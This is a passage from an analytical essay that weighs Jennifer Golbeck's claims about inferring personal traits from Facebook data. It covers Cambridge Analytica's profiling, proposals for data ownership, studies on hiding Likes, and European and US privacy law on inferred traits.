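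Court papers from Massachusetts gave a more worrying figure of about 10,000 apps. The state's attorney general said these apps "may also have misappropriated and/or misused" personal data, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Facebook suspends tens of thousands of apps following data investigation* (2019). The Samoa Observer's *Facebook suspends thousands of apps but user impact unclear* reports that Facebook described them as having characteristics "associated with higher risks of data misuse". Neither description proves that the apps misused data.

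Outsiders could not check, because Facebook had put a law firm in charge of the review and then claimed legal privilege over its records. In 2021 the state's highest court held that most of the documents the attorney general wanted were protected as work prepared for litigation, but it sent the case back for a decision on how much Facebook had to release, according to Justia's summary of *Attorney General v. Facebook, Inc*.

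Another lawsuit revealed an internal Facebook document that counted nearly 90,000 developers in China and more than 42,000 in Russia with access to user data (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2023). Meta, Facebook's parent company, replied that the documents concerned "a different product at a different time", according to The Hill's *Senators press Zuckerberg over risk from Facebook developers in China, Russia* (2023). Developers with access did not necessarily misuse the data, so these numbers do not settle the question either. Facebook's records could show what an app had collected, but not whether its developer had later sold a copy, a weakness Golbeck had noticed when building her own apps. Her guess about misuse may be right, but she was too certain when she said "I'm sure".

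### Did the profiling work?

Golbeck told Young that her algorithms "find out things about you, which is what Cambridge Analytica was doing". This accurately describes what the firm attempted. The ICO found that Kogan used quiz results and Likes to model the personalities of app users and their friends. SCL matched his data to voter and consumer records by name, date of birth and location. It then used machine learning to score about 30 million American voters on partisanship and other measures, and grouped similar people as possible targets for advertising.

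The firm's methods were less impressive than its marketing suggested. It relied mainly on free, widely used software. It advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. A list from September 2015 included 570 data points about Likes, and ten about personality, for 30 million people. The models had some success with people whose data had trained them, but the ICO judged them probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the firm's staff also doubted the predictions.

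The Association for Psychological Science's *Cambridge Analytica Scandal Casts Spotlight on Psychographics* quotes Kogan as saying the data was "just not that accurate at the individual level", though good for describing a group such as New Yorkers. He had a reason to play down what he had sold, but the published research supports him. If predicted and tested scores both form bell curves, the 2013 Cambridge study's correlation of 0.43 for openness means that its software would put about 64% of people in the correct half of the population, compared with 50% by guessing. That is poor evidence about one person, but over a large group many of the errors cancel out.

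Other sceptics doubted that personality was very useful in politics. In Sutton's *Shadowy puppet masters or snake oil salesmen?* (2018), the writer Antonio García Martínez objects that the method chains two unreliable guesses, from online behaviour to personality and from personality to politics. Chaining can make a prediction much weaker. Suppose openness correlates at 0.3 with how people respond to a message, and Likes carry no other information about that response. Since openness predicted from Likes correlates at 0.43 with actual openness, it would correlate with the response at only 0.43 × 0.3, or about 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences in how people respond.

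This objection does not apply to everything the firm did. The firm also predicted partisanship directly, and the Cambridge study had found party much easier to predict than personality. But SCL already held voter files and consumer data, and nobody has shown how much the Facebook data added.

Whether the advertising changed votes is a separate question. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan pointed to an analysis of many campaign studies that found an average persuasive effect of zero in general elections. The psychologist Tom Stafford thought effects on turnout were more likely. However, a 2017 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, reported by the Association for Psychological Science, found that people were more likely to buy a product after seeing an advertisement matched to their personality, though buying a product is a much smaller step than changing a vote.

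The ICO could not determine whether any campaign had used Kogan's data, but it concluded that the data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because what he gave SCL was about American voters. Its investigation had gaps, since several senior figures refused interviews and some seized devices were damaged or encrypted. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) also objected to pro-Brexit figures who presented the letter, which was limited in scope, as proof that nobody had done anything wrong.

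Neither Young nor CASE quoted Golbeck as saying that the firm had swung an election, so evidence against that claim would not undermine her position. But she overstated the firm's work when she told CASE that Cambridge Analytica was conducting "psychological experiments on you". In an experiment, researchers change something and measure the response, whereas the ICO described prediction and advertising. The phrase better fits Facebook, which, as Sutton notes, had once altered users' News Feeds for a week to test the effect on their emotions.

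Weak predictions would not excuse taking the data, because the people whose friends took the quiz lost control of their information whether or not anyone learned much from it. But if the predictions were weak, that would count against Golbeck's remark to Young that she and her colleagues could find out "anything we wanted" about people, and the scandal would do little to support her warnings about inference. The 2013 study remains better evidence for those warnings than anything known about Cambridge Analytica. Richterich argues that the involvement of academics made the firm's boasts more believable, and Golbeck's comparison between its work and her own may have had the same effect.

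Golbeck's argument about consent requires only predictions good enough for someone to act on, not the accuracy the firm promised. A campaign can act on poor predictions because showing an advertisement to the wrong voter costs very little. By Kogan's account, SCL paid his company £230,000 for data that he later described as inaccurate about individuals.

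## What regulation and user control does she want, and should people own their data?

If even weak predictions are worth buying, companies will keep making them unless something stops them. In her 2013 talk, Golbeck described three ways to give people more control. Congress could change the law, social media companies could change their policies, or scientists could build tools that protect users.

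She thought changing the law might work best, but she considered it highly unlikely that American politicians would learn about the subject and pass "sweeping changes to intellectual property law". She also expected little from companies soon, because most of them made their money by sharing or exploiting users' data. She therefore looked to scientists. Warning people about a prediction takes much the same research as making one, and she thought scientists would do this work willingly because it was interesting. She proposed software that would tell users how much a Like or a post had improved other people's ability to predict things about them, such as whether they used drugs. She also suggested encryption that would let chosen friends read a post while Facebook could not.

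Scientists can invent such tools without a company's permission, but getting them into use depends partly on the companies she had just doubted. A good warning requires data about many people, most of which the companies hold, and a platform can refuse to carry encrypted posts.

### From public outrage to a duty to protect data

By May 2014 Golbeck was putting more emphasis on the law. She told Van Nuys that the United States needed a big shift from corporate to personal control of data, and she called for outrage to force it. Public anger had already led Maryland and many other states to ban employers from making applicants log in to their Facebook accounts. She even thought that a company selling predictions about drug use might do some good by provoking similar laws. But outrage is less likely in that case, because applicants know when an employer makes them log in but may never learn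 that it has bought a prediction.

She also praised Europe, where people had "much more right over your data". The European Court of Justice had just ruled that a Spanish man could have Google remove search results about the forced sale of his home years earlier. She recognised that his case was simpler than prediction because it concerned a published fact that he could find by searching for his own name.

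After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, she gave Young three proposals for Facebook. Facebook should allow expiry dates on posts. People should be able to see the data Facebook held about them and require the company to delete it, as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would allow from the following month. Facebook should also appoint a board of outside privacy advisers with technical knowledge, who would object to bad ideas whatever the effect on profits. She volunteered to serve on it. In 2019 a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee, though its members were company directors, not outside researchers.

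That year she told Maryland Today that Facebook should take more responsibility for protecting people's data by making no deals to give it to third parties. This was a narrower demand than her earlier ones, because she accepted Facebook's own ad targeting.

### The 2026 talk on data colonialism

Golbeck spoke about surveillance at TED Democracy Philadelphia on 13 June 2026. TED describes the recording, *How surveillance tech erodes your privacy*, as an account of how corporations and governments built a system of "data colonialism" for profit and control. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), Ulises Mejias and Nick Couldry had proposed that term for an emerging social order that appropriates human life through data.

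The fullest eyewitness report is The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Can we eat our way to a stronger democracy?* (2026). Golbeck described how cameras that read licence plates track people's movements. She praised the public outcry that had made Amazon drop a deal giving the surveillance company Flock Safety access to footage from Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras. She argued that a movement against surveillance and large AI data centres "can unite the left and right". The Ring case fits her older belief that public outrage can bring change, but here the pressure worked directly on a company rather than through a legislature.

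Recall's *How Surveillance Tech Erodes Your Privacy* (2026), a machine-generated summary of the video, also lists calls to redefine data ownership and to stop government agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. It does not quote Golbeck, so it is weak evidence of her exact position.

Her view of government seems to have changed. In 2014 she told Van Nuys that she worried less about the National Security Agency than about companies, partly because people could use the law to challenge government surveillance. That reason doesn't hold if agencies can buy the data companies collect.

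### Should people own their data?

In her own words, Golbeck argues more clearly for control than for ownership. The phrase about returning control of information to its "rightful owners" comes from TED's description of her 2013 talk. In the talk itself, she wanted intellectual property law to change "so users control their data", and she imagined companies telling users, "You own your data." Both times she treated ownership as a means of control, and she did not suggest that people should sell their data.

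Under Facebook's terms at the time, users already owned "all of the content and information" they posted, but this did not prevent anyone from analysing their Likes. Existing copyright law would not have helped either, because it protects original expression, not facts, and a Like is a fact about what someone did. Golbeck was therefore right that ownership would require new law.

The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson examined the idea of people owning their data in *Privacy as Intellectual Property?* (2000). She pointed out that people who buy property can usually resell it, whereas someone who gives data to one company often wants to stop it from reaching another. Some data, such as the record of a friendship between two people, also has no obvious single owner.

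The most serious objection, which Barocas and Nissenbaum also raised against consent, is that a company can learn about you from other people's data. Suppose a company wants to predict drug use among 100,000 people and needs data from 1,000 of them to train a model. It offers each person $50, and 1,000 accept. For $50,000, it gets a model that it can apply to the other 99,000, even though they all refused to sell.

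As with consent, the company still needs some data about each of the 99,000 people, and property rights would let those people withhold it. This would give them real protection if the law covered every use of the data and people could detect violations. It would not help where the company can make its guess about a person from their friends' data, since the friends could sell that data.

In *Too Much Data* (2022), the economists Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues showed with a mathematical model that when one person's data reveals information about others, the market price of data falls and people share too much. Someone whose traits a company can already guess has little privacy left to protect, so she may as well accept a low offer. Her data then helps the company guess other people's traits.

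The payments would be small anyway. Facebook made about $22 billion in profit in 2018 and had about 2.3 billion monthly users. If it had divided the whole profit equally, each user would have received less than $10. Americans might have claimed a larger share because they are worth far more to advertisers.

Other economists are more favourable to people owning their data. Jones and Tonetti argued in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) that society gains when data circulates, because many firms can use the same data at once. In their model, firms that own data may hoard it to keep out competitors. Consumers who own it sell it widely but take their privacy into account, and the outcome is close to the best possible. This is a good argument for giving data to consumers instead of firms, but the model includes only the loss of privacy from the use of a person's own data and omits what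 other people's data reveals about them.

Supporters of ownership have also proposed that people bargain through something like a trade union. A large union could hold out for a better price or refuse to license data for predictions about drug use. It would still have to keep companies from recruiting the 1,000 volunteers outside the union.

Lawmakers could answer some of these objections by banning resale and letting people withdraw permission. But the right would then hardly be property, because people could not sell it outright and could always take it back. It would be closer to the European rights Golbeck praised in 2014, and it would serve her stated aim better than a market in data.

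### How many Likes would a user have to hide?

Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2015), a team mostly from New York University, tested whether users could block an inference without leaving Facebook. In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, they rebuilt the Cambridge model using myPersonality data on 164,883 Americans. In the model, a person's score for a trait is the sum of the weights assigned to their Likes. They assumed that a company would target the 10% of people with the highest scores.

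For each targeted person, the researchers removed the Like that raised the score most, then the next, until the person fell below the cut-off. For example, someone with a score of 10 could get below a cut-off of 6 by removing two Likes with weights of 3 and 2. They called this "cloaking". Friends could still see the Like, but the prediction software would ignore it.

People had to hide only about seven Likes on average, or 2 to 3% of their total. The figures in the table come from the shorter workshop version by Chen and colleagues (2016). The table's last column shows the results after the researchers switched to a different prediction method, naive Bayes.

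| Trait predicted | Likes to hide, everyone targeted | People who had the trait | People who did not | Everyone targeted, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay (men) | 5.7 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 17.8 |
| IQ of 130 or more | 6.6 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 21.9 |
| Democrat | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 65.4 |
| Female | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 320.7 |
| Muslim | 11.7 | 27.8 | 2.9 | 31.1 |
| Drug use | 12.2 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 20.5 |
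| Average of 23 traits | 7.5 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 50.6 |

Wrong guesses were usually easier to block than correct ones, but drug use was an exception. A non-user mistaken for a drug user, the case Golbeck worried about, would have to hide about 12 Likes, as many as a real user.

Naive Bayes makes it harder for users to control what a company infers, because it treats every Like as separate evidence, even when the same people tend to click several of them. If fans of a singer usually like three of her pages, logistic regression spreads the weight over all three, while naive Bayes counts each in full, so a fan has to hide more of them. The 2015 version of the study found that switching from logistic regression to naive Bayes reduced predictive performance by only about 5% on average, excluding predictions of gender. A company could therefore offer users a tool for hiding Likes and make it nearly useless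 without losing much predictive performance.

Even the low figures depend on a lot of help from the company, which would have to tell users which Likes mattered and ignore those Likes afterwards. Users would have to repeat the process for each trait, though some Likes would count towards several. A person who has just dropped out of the top 10% is still near the top, so a company that widened its target to 20% would probably include them again.

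New Likes can also undo the protection people get from hiding old ones. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023) accepts that the earlier method works when people first hide their Likes, but looks for a way to protect them from closely related inferences later. It suggests that platforms let users choose which inferences to avoid, then hide the relevant data for them. Users would not have to judge individual Likes, which Golbeck says they cannot do.

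### Deleting old posts

Golbeck's own precautions are stricter. Around the end of 2013, she deleted almost everything she had posted or liked on Facebook, about 30,000 items, which took two weeks. Every week after that, she removed anything more than three weeks old. By 2018 she was running a program called Facebook Timeline Cleaner every two weeks to delete anything more than two weeks old. She told Young that as a result none of the prediction algorithms worked on her.

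In the same interview, she said of these algorithms that "you can't hide from them". The two remarks are partly compatible, because she meant that people cannot tell which acts reveal things about them, and deleting everything avoids having to choose. But her claim that the algorithms fail on her is doubtful. Facebook was less than ten years old when she began deleting, so 30,000 items means an average of at least 115 every two weeks. If she kept using the site at that rate, there would usually be dozens of items for software to analyse. The early studies had attempted predictions from far fewer.

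Deletion also doesn't remove copies that others have already made. Golbeck conceded to CASE that Facebook might keep an archive, but said that deletion kept old posts from third parties. She claimed that downloading an archive and storing it elsewhere "gives you back 90 percent of the control". She gave no basis for the number, which is hard to reconcile with the possibility that Facebook still holds everything.

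Other tracking does not depend on posts. Golbeck told Van Nuys that she had about five tracker-blocking programs in her main browser, and kept a second browser open because some websites stopped working in the first. In *All Eyes on You* (2014), an essay for *Psychology Today*, she wrote that a blocker had reported nearly 16,000 attempts to access her data in one month. Few people would go to this much trouble, and she noted that as many as a quarter of American Facebook users had never checked their privacy settings.

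### Would warnings help?

The same essay contains evidence against relying on user control. Laura Brandimarte of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues found that people disclosed more about themselves when they had more control over publication, even when it was clear that more strangers would see what they disclosed. The feeling of control distracted them from what others could do with the information. An expiry date or a privacy dashboard could likewise make people comfortable enough to share more while companies go on copying and analysing the data.

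Warnings might avoid this problem because they draw attention to the risk. But most Likes change a prediction very little, so a warning after every Like would seldom be informative, and people would soon learn to ignore it. Chen and colleagues' method suggests a better design. It starts with an inference the software has made and shows the user the few Likes responsible, which is more useful than hundreds of minor warnings.

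Language models have made another kind of warning easier to build. Before posting, a writer can ask a model to guess their politics from the draft, just as a stranger could after it is posted. But the writer may have to send the draft to another company to do this.

### What the law says about inferred traits

European law comes closest to what Golbeck wants. The GDPR restricts the use of data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, and usually requires explicit consent or another specific justification. In 2022 the European Court of Justice held that this covers data that reveals such traits indirectly, such as a spouse's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. A year later, in a case about Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The GDPR does not give personality and intelligence this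 special protection, but ordinary data protection rules still apply to them.

In another 2023 ruling, the court decided that a credit agency's automatic score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR allows such decisions only in limited circumstances. The same reasoning could apply to Golbeck's imaginary company that rates job applicants for employers, even though the employer makes the final choice.

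Privacy protection in the United States varies by state. California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone, including their psychological trends and intelligence. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must generally include these inferences when people ask for their data. But the right to deletion covers information collected from the person, which may not include a business's own guesses. Other states continue to add laws, most recently Vermont, Alabama and Oklahoma, according to Science Friday.

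Maryland, Golbeck's state, passed one of the strictest state privacy laws, the Online Data Privacy Act, which applies to data processing from April 2026. It bans the sale of sensitive data and lets companies collect or use such data only when this is strictly necessary for a product or service the person has requested. The ban on sales applies even if the person consents, so the law relies less on consent than most. Its definition of sensitive data includes data "revealing" religion, health or sexual orientation, which plausibly covers inferences, though it does not mention them explicitly. The definition does not include political views. The act also does not protect people acting in an employment context, which could exclude many of the job applicants Golbeck had in mind.

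Those applicants already had some protection when she gave her talk. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires an employer that buys a background report to get the applicant's written permission and to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants can also dispute mistakes. In 2012 the data company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had sold profiles to recruiters without following the act. Golbeck was therefore wrong to tell her audience that they would have "absolutely no control" over her imaginary company's reports. Disputing one would still be difficult, because an applicant can use documents to show that a criminal record belongs to someone else but has none to prove that she does not use drugs.
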